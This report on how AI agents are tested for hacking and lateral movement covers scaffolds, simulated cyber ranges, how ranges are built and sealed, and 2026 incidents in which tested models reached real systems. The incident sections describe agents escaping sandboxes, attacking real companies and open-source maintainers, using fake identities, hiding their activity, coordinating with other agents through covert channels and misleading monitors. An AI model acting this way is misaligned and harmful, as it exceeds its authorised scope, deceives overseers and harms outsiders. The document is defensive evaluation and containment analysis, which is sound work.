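Consent gave the evaluators access to weaknesses that nobody had designed for a test, but every owner set limits. The university banned phishing and disruption, AISI excluded its production platform, and the government offered only published code. These limits make an agent look weaker than an intruder who ignores them. Other arrangements make it look stronger, such as the student account and the IT staff who let suspicious actions proceed. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the university scores could understate or overstate what the agents could do in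 a real attack.

Even a rough ranking of the models by score would be unreliable, because the scores depend on the scaffold and on whether the model refuses the task, as well as on ability. At the university, GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS, 38.6 with Codex and 19.4 with CyAgent, so the choice of scaffold could nearly triple its total. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 did almost as well with CyAgent (45.9% solved) as with ARTEMIS (48.6%). Claude Code, another existing scaffold, refused the university task and found nothing, but the same Claude model did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS.

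Chance matters too, because each agent had only one scored run. The mixed-model ARTEMIS beat the person below it by 5.2 points, and a critical rating alone was worth 8, so one more finding by that person could have reversed the order. Most flaws were found by only one or two people, so a contestant's score depended heavily on which of the 8,000 machines they happened to examine. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small for proper statistical tests.

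The government project was even less suited to comparing models. Its teams built their own tools and adopted whatever had worked best the week before, which is a good way to find flaws but doesn't test every model under the same conditions. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it. That may well be true of scanning code, but the project gives no reason to think it also applies to an agent finding its own way through a network.

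AISI used its ranges to compare GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026 that anyone can download, with older models that their developers keep private. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out seven months earlier. To make the same comparison with live tests, an evaluator would have needed a network that stayed unchanged from one model to the next. Lin and colleagues now plan to build runnable replicas of real environments so that researchers can repeat their tests over a longer period.

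## What kinds of simulated network stand in for a real one, and how is one built?

The replicas that Lin and colleagues plan are one of several substitutes for a live network. The cheapest is just a program that tracks which imaginary hosts the attacker controls, while the most expensive includes working industrial equipment. The substitutes differ in fidelity, or how closely they match real networks, and an evaluator who picks a cheap one has to assume that the attacker could carry out some of the steps a real intrusion requires.

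| Substitute | How an agent moves to another host | What it can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract simulator | Picks an action from a list | Planning a route | Carrying out any step of it |
| Network of containers | Attacks real software, almost always on Linux | Exploiting flaws one after another | Windows accounts and most company monitoring |
| Virtual machines | Attacks full operating systems, including Windows | Movement through something like a company network | Physical effects and the habits of real staff |
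| Physical equipment | Reaches the controllers that run machinery | Whether an intrusion can disturb a physical process | Often the office network the intruder came through |

### Attacks as moves on a graph

An abstract simulator represents a network as a graph, with a point for each host and lines between hosts that can connect. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim is a widely used example. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) describes its graph as one where each point lists a host's operating system, services, known flaws and firewall rules, and where the agent sees only part of the graph at first.

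The agent attacks by choosing from a set of actions. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) describes one called "connect", which completes a lateral movement by using a saved credential to take over another host. In a simulated battery company, the attacker could move from the laptop to the file server with this single action, using the employee's credential. The program would check whether the credential is valid there and, if so, mark the server as captured. There would be no actual server, and the agent would have no error message to interpret if the login failed.

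This makes simulators very fast. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *AEGIS* that real attack steps take minutes, while simulated ones take milliseconds. Ten thousand moves would take about a week at one minute each, but only ten seconds at one millisecond each. That speed suits reinforcement learning, which trains a program by letting it try actions repeatedly and rewarding the ones that work.

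Some simulators also train defenders. CyberBattleSim's original defender is a fixed part of the environment, but the 2023 paper adds one that learns. CybORG, a similar simulator, focuses on defence. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, 2026) presents a newer simulator based on graphs of possible attacks and defences.

A simulator can show whether an agent chooses a sensible route through a network, but not whether it could carry out the steps. Carrying them out was the harder part for language models in 2025. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 test networks, with five attempts at each, first from an ordinary command line and then through a scaffold also called Incalmo. The scaffold lets the model choose from five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to a host, and has specialised programs carry them out. The model reached at least one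 target in 3 networks from the command line and in 37 with the scaffold.

A simulator would probably have missed most of this weakness, because it gives every agent something like Incalmo's list of tasks. Anthropic, which worked on the project with Carnegie Mellon University, acknowledges that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these networks in mind, which partly explains the gap. But there is other evidence that simulators have limits, as Tung and colleagues note that attack strategies learned in them transfer poorly to real environments.

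### Containers and virtual machines

A container packages a program with the files it needs but uses the core of the operating system on the computer it runs on. Dozens of containers can run on one ordinary server. The software inside is real, so the agent has to find a flaw, exploit it and deal with whatever goes wrong.

The flat layout that Ghanem criticised in capture-the-flag tasks comes more from how people usually build them than from a limit of containers. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) arranged Linux containers in layers, so that an agent can reach the next layer only from a foothold in the one before. AISI considered adding similar barriers to its own containers but decided against it because, Ghanem explained, AISI would still have had trouble running anything other than Linux or monitoring the network as a company would.

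AISI chose virtual machines instead. A program called a hypervisor divides each of its powerful physical servers into many virtual computers, each with a complete operating system. The builders can then lay out the network however they like and install old, unpatched software on it fairly safely. However, virtual machines take a lot of computing power. A Windows virtual machine needs several gigabytes of memory, and ten copies of a fifty-host network require 500 virtual machines.

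Virtual machines are the practical choice for any range that includes Active Directory, such as Zero Energy with its three forests. They can also run the security products companies use. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a lateral movement test on an isolated Active Directory network with endpoint protection, software that watches each host for malicious activity. On such a network, an agent with a valid credential may still fail to move to another host, because the security software may block the attempt or the service the agent needs may not be running.

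### Ranges with machinery

Some intrusions matter mainly for their effects on physical equipment, such as a pump or a power line. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, operates a model of a water treatment plant that combines computers with a physical process. PNNL had Claude Sonnet 4 re-enact attacks on it in summer 2025, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. The laboratory estimates that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks.

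In one run, a tool the researchers had given Claude for getting past a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to a different known method. An abstract simulator would not have allowed this, because an agent there can take only the actions its builders listed.

A range with realistic machinery may still not test movement realistically. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (Pramadi, Spyridopoulos and Kumar, 2026) reviewed earlier industrial test networks and found that most copied the control equipment but left out the office network, so an agent can't practise getting from an office laptop to the control room on them.

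Their own range, SIMPLE-ICS, is entirely virtual. It includes office machines, industrial controllers and connected sensors, and it simulates the factory in software. The builders accepted less realism at the end of the route so that the range could include the whole route, which is a good trade if the evaluator wants to measure lateral movement.

### Building a range with six hosts

An evaluator building a range based on the battery company starts with the harm she is worried about, here the theft of research by someone who already controls an office laptop. Pramadi and colleagues began in a similar way, using their research goal to decide what kind of attacker to imitate and reports of real attacks to decide what that attacker does. *ARENA* (2026) notes that such public threat reports overwhelmingly omit software versions, so a program cannot turn one into a test network without an analyst's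 help.

Her network plan has three subnets and six hosts:

| Subnet | Host | Function in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Employee's laptop | The attacker's foothold |
| Office | Colleague's laptop | A false lead |
| Shared servers | File server | Stores the office's documents |
| Shared servers | Account server | Runs Active Directory |
| Research | Maintenance machine | Lets engineers service the research server |
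| Research | Research server | Holds the formulas |

The firewall rules matter as much as the hosts. The laptops can contact the shared servers but nothing in the research subnet. The file server can contact the maintenance machine, which is the only machine that can contact the research server. If she mistakenly let a laptop contact the research server directly, the test might require one move instead of three.

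Next she creates accounts and decides which machines each one can log in to. The employee's account works on the employee's own laptop and the file server. The IT administrator's account works on every office machine and on the maintenance machine. The research server accepts only a separate research account.

She also adds invoices, old emails and a memo on the file server that mentions the maintenance machine. An intruder learns about a real network from documents like these, and Ghanem warned that they are hard to include unless someone designs the range as a whole.

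The planted route consists of three weaknesses. The employee's credential opens the file server, the administrator's credential is still on that server from a recent login, and the maintenance machine stores the credential for the research account. An agent that spends an hour on the colleague's laptop will find nothing and must work out for itself that it should turn back.

The evaluator also gives the agent a separate virtual machine to run on, as in the Zero Energy runs. She connects the machine to the office subnet and supplies the employee's credential, since this is an assumed-compromise test. She also has to decide how much to tell the agent about the network.

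For the goal, she uses a flag, as in capture-the-flag tasks. She places a random string in the file of formulas and changes it for every run. A program outside the range checks the agent's answer, because the evaluator shouldn't rely on the agent's own report of success. AEGIS, Tung and colleagues' system for finding attack routes, has its agent create a file on the target host and then checks separately that the file exists, because language models cannot reliably judge their own work.

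Human experts should attack the range before any model does. They can confirm that the intended route works, show how long it takes, and find shortcuts the builder missed. SpecterOps, which designed ranges for AISI, advertises scenarios with known completion paths in *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

A range can be impossible to solve even if every machine in it is running, so its builders also need to confirm that it can be solved. Jiang and colleagues generated 200 ranges, of which 190 passed technical checks on their machines and connections. An AI agent with instructions for each individual attack completed only 120 of those 190, even after retries. The other 70 may have been impossible, and every model scores zero on an impossible range.

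Logging has to cover both the agent and the network. The scaffold records each command and reply, while the hosts send records of logins and network traffic to storage the agent cannot alter. Pramadi and colleagues tested SIMPLE-ICS partly by checking that each attack technique left evidence in these records. Good logs help the evaluator distinguish an agent's failure from a server crash. Jiang and colleagues discarded 73 recorded attempts because the range had failed.

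Once everything works, the evaluator saves a snapshot, a copy of the state of every machine, and starts each run from it. A restored Windows machine may start up with its clock out of date, and by default Active Directory can reject a login if the clocks on the two machines involved differ by more than five minutes. Many builders write the whole range as code so that they can rebuild it automatically. The range must also be isolated, so that an agent looking for the research server cannot end up on a server that belongs to someone else.

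### MHBench and the Equifax replica

Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo on MHBench, a set of 40 networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. They designed ten of the networks by hand and wrote a program to generate the other thirty.

The generator creates two to four subnets, exposes one to the outside and connects them at random. It puts seven to fifteen hosts in each and picks 30% of those in the inner subnets as targets. It then draws a path from the attacker to each target and adds a weakness at every link, such as a known flaw in a service or a password in a readable file. Another program confirms that a valid path leads to every target. All traffic can pass in both directions between connected subnets, so these networks are much more open than the battery company's.

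The best-known hand-designed network is based on the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. The attackers got into two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. On one of them, they found unencrypted credentials for databases on a separate network, and took personal data from 48 databases.

Singer and colleagues worked from a congressional report on the breach. Their replica has two vulnerable web servers and 48 database hosts filled with invented addresses and social security numbers. They put the credentials on one web server, chosen at random. In one reported run, Incalmo with Sonnet 4 broke into the wrong server first, found no way further into the network from there, and tried the other.

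The replica is a less demanding test of lateral movement than its 50 hosts suggest, because the route is short. A single file gives access to all 48 databases, so an agent that finds it only has to repeat the same move. This matches the real breach, and it shows why the number of hosts is a poor guide to a range's difficulty.

The three networks that Incalmo never solved may be more informative about movement. They required the agent to scan from outside the network and then again from inside, and the model seemed not to account for possible differences between the results. Scanning again from each new foothold is a basic skill for moving through a segmented network.

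Singer and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on public reports and earlier research for their designs because companies keep the details of their networks private. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, which Anthropic says made them easier to compromise.

### How RangeFactory joins flaws into routes

Jiang and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, wanted far more ranges than people could build by hand. Public collections offer hundreds of small environments that each contain one piece of vulnerable software, but putting three of them in a row rarely produces a working route. When the researchers joined them at random, only 4% of the combinations had an attack that the validating agent could complete from start to finish.

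A combination can fail because breaking into one host doesn't provide what the next attack needs. A web server flaw that only lets the attacker read files won't support an attack that has to run a program from that server. A combination can also seem workable in the design but fail in practice, for example because a firewall blocks a reply the attack depends on.

RangeFactory, which the team presented in August 2026, tackles both problems by having AI agents carry out the attacks. One agent breaks into each environment separately. Another tests what the break-in allows, such as running commands or contacting hosts deeper in the network. RangeFactory stores the abilities that these tests confirm, along with instructions for repeating the attack. Of 257 environments, 239 became building blocks, which cover 122 products and flaws published between 2010 and 2026.

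The 20 network layouts are five designs, each in four sizes. Every design has three layers, with a place for one vulnerable host in each. RangeFactory fills the places in order and abandons a combination as soon as one break-in doesn't provide what the next one needs. It examined 23,789 combinations and rejected 92% of them without building anything. The rest were 1,840 candidate ranges, made up of 460 routes, each in four network sizes.

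An agent then attempted the complete attack on each candidate. It had the stored instructions but could not see the objectives that prove success. When it failed, another agent diagnosed the cause. If the attacker had made a mistake, it got another try. If the hosts were incompatible, RangeFactory dropped the candidate and recorded the conflict to avoid it in later combinations. Of the candidates, 1,148, or 62%, passed. The resulting collection, called RangeBench, contains 287 different routes, each in four sizes.

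Passing shows that a range has a working route, but the check can also reject ranges that have one. The agents that built and checked the ranges all used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the researchers gave 150 of the rejected candidates to another model, Kimi-K3, it completed 12. RangeBench therefore excludes some workable ranges that were too hard for DeepSeek-V4-Pro even with instructions, which may make the collection easier overall.

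### What happened as attacks got deeper

Jiang and colleagues tested four models on all 1,148 ranges, without the stored instructions. Each model had one attempt per range, limited to one hour and 300 turns. The researchers told the agents the network's layout, which published flaw affected each target, and any credentials they would need.

| Model | Took the first host | Took the second | Took all three | Finished, of runs that took the first |
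|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | about 50% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | about 45% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | about 31% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

(The rounded figures follow from the average progress that the researchers report for each model.)

Between a quarter and a half of the runs that got into the network failed to finish, so a test that stopped at the first host would have greatly overestimated every model's ability to complete an attack. Yet the later hosts don't seem to have been harder than the first. Kimi-K3 took the first host in 73.8% of its runs. Once it had the first, it took the second 87% of the time, and once it had the second, it took the third 87% of the time. If its success rate had been 73.8% at every host, it would have finished about 40% of the ranges instead of 55.7%.

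The other models show the same pattern. Much of the drop in success at greater depth could therefore come from having to succeed three times in a row. Refusals also count as failures and would tend to happen early, which lowers the first-host figures. Jiang and colleagues note that they would need runs starting from a standard foothold to test whether the later attacks are harder in themselves.

The information given to the agents made a much larger difference. Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of the ranges when it had only an entry address and a goal. Adding a map of the network raised this to 20.1%, and also adding the services, flaws and credentials raised it to 55.7%. An intruder rarely gets a list of which flaw is on which machine, so the 15.4% figure is the closest to a real attack.

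Extra hosts mostly slowed the agents down. Increasing the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50 reduced Kimi-K3's success rate from 60.8% to 50.2% and raised its median number of tool calls from 104 to 177. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median run on the largest networks took about an hour, the time limit, so they might have done better with more time to search.

These numbers are less precise than one would expect from 1,148 ranges, because the four sizes of each route are not independent tests. The researchers cautiously estimate that each model's overall score could be off by eight percentage points in either direction. The gap between Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6-Luna is too wide to be due to chance in which routes were tested, but the gaps between models with neighbouring scores might be.

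RangeBench also covers only one kind of movement. Every route is a straight line through three Linux hosts, each with a published flaw, and none includes a Windows domain. The battery company's attacker moved by finding credentials and working out where they would be accepted, so even a perfect score on RangeBench would be weak evidence that a model could do the same.

### Building by hand or by program

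Building a range by hand is slow. Tung and colleagues report that experts took up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack routes for CIDeX 2025, a large cyber defence exercise in Singapore. RangeFactory needed about 26 minutes of machine time per accepted range, including time spent on rejected candidates. That figure excludes the initial attacks on each building block, and the researchers did not record how many hours people spent setting up the system.

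The two figures are also for very different networks. The CIDeX network had 46 hosts, including 30 Windows workstations, 7 Windows servers and an Active Directory system. Tung and colleagues ran two existing scaffolds on it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, three times each. Both found hosts and possible flaws, but neither reached lateral movement. Anthropic reports that the same model, using only a command line, completed MHBench's Equifax replica in some trials.

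The comparison is rough because the scaffolds differed and technical faults ended the CIDeX runs early. Still, a model that can take over a simple replica may make no progress on a network with more clutter and fewer obvious weaknesses.

Few people can build such networks, and Ghanem suggested that they are mostly busy defending real ones. He also found that many existing ranges suited other purposes, such as training people or testing the narrower AI programs of the early 2020s.

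Generated ranges are clearly more varied than hand-built ones. A model might do well on a single hand-built range because its training happened to cover one piece of software on it, but that kind of luck is unlikely to hold across 287 routes. A generator can also change one thing at a time, as Jiang and colleagues did with network size, whereas two hand-built ranges usually differ in dozens of ways. The variety still has limits, since RangeBench changes the software from one range to the next but keeps the same three-layer plan.

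AEGIS combines the two approaches by generating attack routes on a network that people have already built. It has full access to every host, tries possible attacks one by one, and then searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. Tung and colleagues say this cut the work from months to days. CIDeX participants rated the generated routes and the human-written ones similarly for believability, challenge, engagement and how much they learned. Those ratings concern the training of human defenders, so they don't show that the routes would be equally good for testing AI attackers.

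A few carefully built Windows networks seem more useful than a thousand small Linux ones for deciding whether to release a model, because they are closer to what an intruder would face. Generated ranges are better for measuring how success changes with depth, information or network size, which requires many comparable tests.

### When the answers are in the training data

A model's training data may include the solution to a published range, as with capture-the-flag puzzles. Singer and colleagues released MHBench's code, along with the prompt and logs of a successful attack on the Equifax replica, so that others could check and extend their work, but this material may now be in the training data of later models.

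Jiang and colleagues keep their attack instructions and full solutions separate from the benchmark and release them only for research under controlled conditions. But they also collected 5,541 records of attacks on RangeBench and suggest that developers could use them to train future agents. An agent trained on those records would already have practised on the ranges meant to test it.

Even a new range can contain flaws that models already know. RangeFactory uses published flaws as its building blocks, and many of them have public instructions for reproducing them. Jiang and colleagues accept that some of the benefit of naming the flaws may come from models already knowing them. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's account that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the Equifax replica by instantly recognising the flaw and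 writing working attack code without looking anything up.

That ability is real and would help a criminal against any company that had not installed the update, but it is weaker evidence that the model can find its way around an unfamiliar network. The distinction matters most for a planted route, because a model that remembers where the builders put the credentials can skip the search the range was meant to measure.

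Keeping a range private gives the best protection against leaks, but it also stops outsiders from checking the results. Alternatively, an evaluator can use a generator to produce new routes after a model has finished training and discard them after use. These routes would contain familiar flaws in an unfamiliar order and layout. An evaluator with only an old public range can move the credentials to a different host and see whether the model's score falls.

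## How is a range sealed, and what happened when models reached real systems?

A range protects outsiders only if the agent inside it cannot reach them. In the summer of 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed tests in which models had acted on computers belonging to people outside the test. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier. In the others, the models already had internet access, either because the evaluators had chosen to allow it or because nobody had noticed the connection was open.

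### The barriers around a range

A range's most important barrier is that it has no route to the internet. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes sandboxes as isolated environments that limit a model's access to external systems, and a range is in effect a large sandbox containing a network. The evaluator who built the six-host copy of the battery company would connect the copy's virtual machines only to one another. The model usually runs on its developer's servers, so some text must cross the boundary. The scaffold can sit outside the range and relay that text, so nothing inside needs its own internet connection.

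An agent without internet access still needs software, so the evaluator can put copies of common tools, code packages and manuals on a server inside the range. The collection should be fixed, because fetching anything new on request would require a connection to the outside.

Credentials need the same separation, because a test of lateral movement rewards an agent for finding passwords and trying them wherever it can. A password in the range must not work on any real system. An evaluator could break this rule by accident, for example by leaving the key to her own cloud account on a host she used it to set up.

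Builders can also reveal information by accident. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The names and addresses in a range should belong to nobody. Internet standards set aside some addresses and domain endings for private use or testing, and these lead nowhere on the public internet. The choice of name matters only if the seal fails, because an agent told to attack a made-up company may then find a real one with the same name.

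Live monitoring and a stop switch are there in case an agent gets past every other safeguard. The monitoring covers the agent's commands and any traffic at the edge of the range. The switch cuts the network and shuts down every machine, because programs the agent started may keep running after the model stops. An evaluator can use the switch at the first sign of something odd, since a false alarm wastes only one run.

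She also has to test the seal before each run, because a colleague may have changed a firewall rule since the last test. She can try to reach an outside address from every machine the agent might control, and cancel the run if any attempt succeeds.

### Why some evaluators leave the internet on

Human attackers look up documentation and download tools as they work. A model that can't do this may fail only because it lacks a program that any attacker could easily download, and the evaluator would then underestimate its ability. Local copies of documentation and tools solve much of the problem, but the evaluator has to guess in advance which ones the model will need.

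For this reason, AISI left internet access on in some of its cyber ranges, having judged the risk acceptable with earlier models (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests. Both choices were common in the field.

An open connection also makes the measurement less reliable. The agent may find a published solution to its task, and websites change between runs. Agents in different runs can also affect one another through public websites, which undoes much of the benefit of giving each run its own copy of the network.

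A compromise is to allow connections only to a short list of sites, or to let agents download material but not send anything. Both can still leak information, because even requesting a page sends some out. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so its hacking evaluations had the least restricted internet access.

### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. Their instructions identified the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. The intended boundary was therefore the edge of the range, but nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do with the internet connection.

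AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs. The division by model looks like this, with some entries worked out by subtraction:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained attempt by a Mythos 5 agent at a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people install. The agent proposed a change to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

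The agent also messaged real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. GPT-5.6 Sol acted less aggressively. It used an account key that another agent had left in public, opened accounts with outside network services, and made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. OpenAI says the server setup didn't work and there is no evidence that anyone outside connected to it.

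The table suggests that Mythos 5 strayed in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, but these rates are unreliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published its own GitHub credentials so that other agents could use them. Some of the nine runs might have stayed within bounds if an earlier agent had not left this material.

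AISI blames several features of the test. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look as if no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents strayed even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the activity had begun on 25 July. Nobody had set up a monitor to watch the agents as they worked. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It notified GitHub, which helped remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the other people affected.

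AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests, and could resume most of the work. Evaluators must now justify turning on internet access. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, which should make its tests safer and its scores more reliable.

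### The tests that should have been offline

Anthropic's incidents came from capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular, the company behind *CyScenarioBench*. The tasks were supposed to have no internet connection, a much stricter boundary than AISI's, and the models' instructions said there was none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also did not limit where a model could look for the flag.

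One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and broke into its systems. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a later, longer assessment, Anthropic (2026) adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

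In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software is installed from. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

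Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to search 141,006 old runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything either, although the earliest activity dated from April.

That search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

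The four incidents cover seven runs, a tiny fraction of those Anthropic searched. That fraction understates how common the behaviour is, because most of the transcripts probably came from tests that were properly closed off from the internet. A fairer rate would count only runs in which a model had an open connection and a task it could not easily finish, but Anthropic doesn't give that number.

OpenAI's models had a similar accident in Irregular's environment. According to OpenAI, another fictional target's name matched a real domain, and a model exploited the real website, then used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular identified no effects beyond that site's own data. It paused the evaluations, added safeguards and began writing a paper on containment. It also told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models. Meta has also disclosed incidents involving its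 coding model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*.

These mistakes were ordinary, and simple checks could have caught them. Trying to contact an outside address before each run would probably have revealed the open connection, and searching for the fictional company's name would have turned up the real one. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since hardened its test environments, added monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and set requirements for partners who test unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

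### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran CyberGym, a benchmark that measures how well models find software flaws, in an environment that was meant to be isolated. The agents being tested exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with the leading American models, but their guardrails got in the way. It used the openly available GLM-5.2 instead.

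Early accounts understated the incident. The Indian Express described two agents that had retrieved benchmark answers from Hugging Face. In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was secondary.

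According to Eastern Eye, agents in OpenAI's cyber tests had been leaving one another messages in an internal database, and they found another channel after researchers removed the first. This may have been a warning. If it came before the Hugging Face attack, as the account suggests, it was a good moment to use the stop switch, because agents that are supposed to work separately have already crossed one boundary when they start to communicate.

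Checking for an open route before the run would not have prevented this incident, because the way out depended on a flaw that nobody knew about. Evaluators need a second barrier behind the first, built from different software so that one flaw doesn't open both, and a monitor that raises the alarm when an agent is between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company responded with stricter controls on training and evaluation. The company later began monitoring all tool use by Astra models, with alerts to people who can stop the work, and paused any work that didn't yet comply.

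### Did the models take real machines for part of the exercise?

Anthropic at first said that its models treated whatever they found as part of the simulation because they had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In its later assessment, it withdrew much of this account, saying that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

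Early in the PyPI run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then wrongly concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year as 2026. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when Anthropic showed them individual outputs from the run without the earlier context.

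Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from points within the run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An honest mistake is therefore unlikely to explain the whole run, since a model that was simply mistaken should have changed its behaviour as the evidence got stronger.

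Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was allowed to attack, because the name matched and the systems were reachable. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An instruction listing the permitted systems might therefore have helped with Opus 4.7, but it probably wouldn't have been enough for Mythos 5.

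The research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped the attack after discovering its mistake, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the run, it usually continued.

The evidence from AISI's runs is also mixed. In reasoning quoted by iTnews, Mythos 5 wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real," yet it apparently treated the developers on GitHub as part of the scenario. According to AISI's technical report, excerpted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

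A model can therefore be right that a machine is real and still be wrong about whether it is allowed to attack that machine, which depends on the owner's permission. Clearer instructions can reduce mistakes about both, but evaluators can't rely on instructions to contain an agent. Axios reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations at least some of the time. AISI counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to complete the task as cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

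The model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested monitors that read a transcript after a run, including the model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident because they accepted Mythos 5's claims that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the same behaviour reliably. A monitor that checks where traffic is going would be harder to mislead with such claims, and AISI's agents were detected through their traffic.

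Speed also matters, because the PyPI package ran on 15 systems within an hour. In August, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded to the incidents by saying that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough" and calling for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and clear plans for dealing with the unexpected.

### Testing on a simulated internet

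Sealing a range prevents these accidents, but it also hides whether a model would leave the permitted area if it could. OpenAI needed to know this about GPT-6 Astra because its safeguards had to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by criminals.

AISI tested this without putting anyone at risk. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the institute gave Astra difficult cyber challenges on which earlier attempts had failed, along with what looked like accidental internet access. There was no real network, and another model wrote the reply whenever Astra used a tool. If Astra tried to send code to an open-source project, for example, a model could invent the website's response and the maintainer's objections.

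On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. A run counted if the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on a target outside its scope. Another published figure of 12% (60 out of 499) counts challenges instead of runs, so it isn't a second estimate of the same rate.

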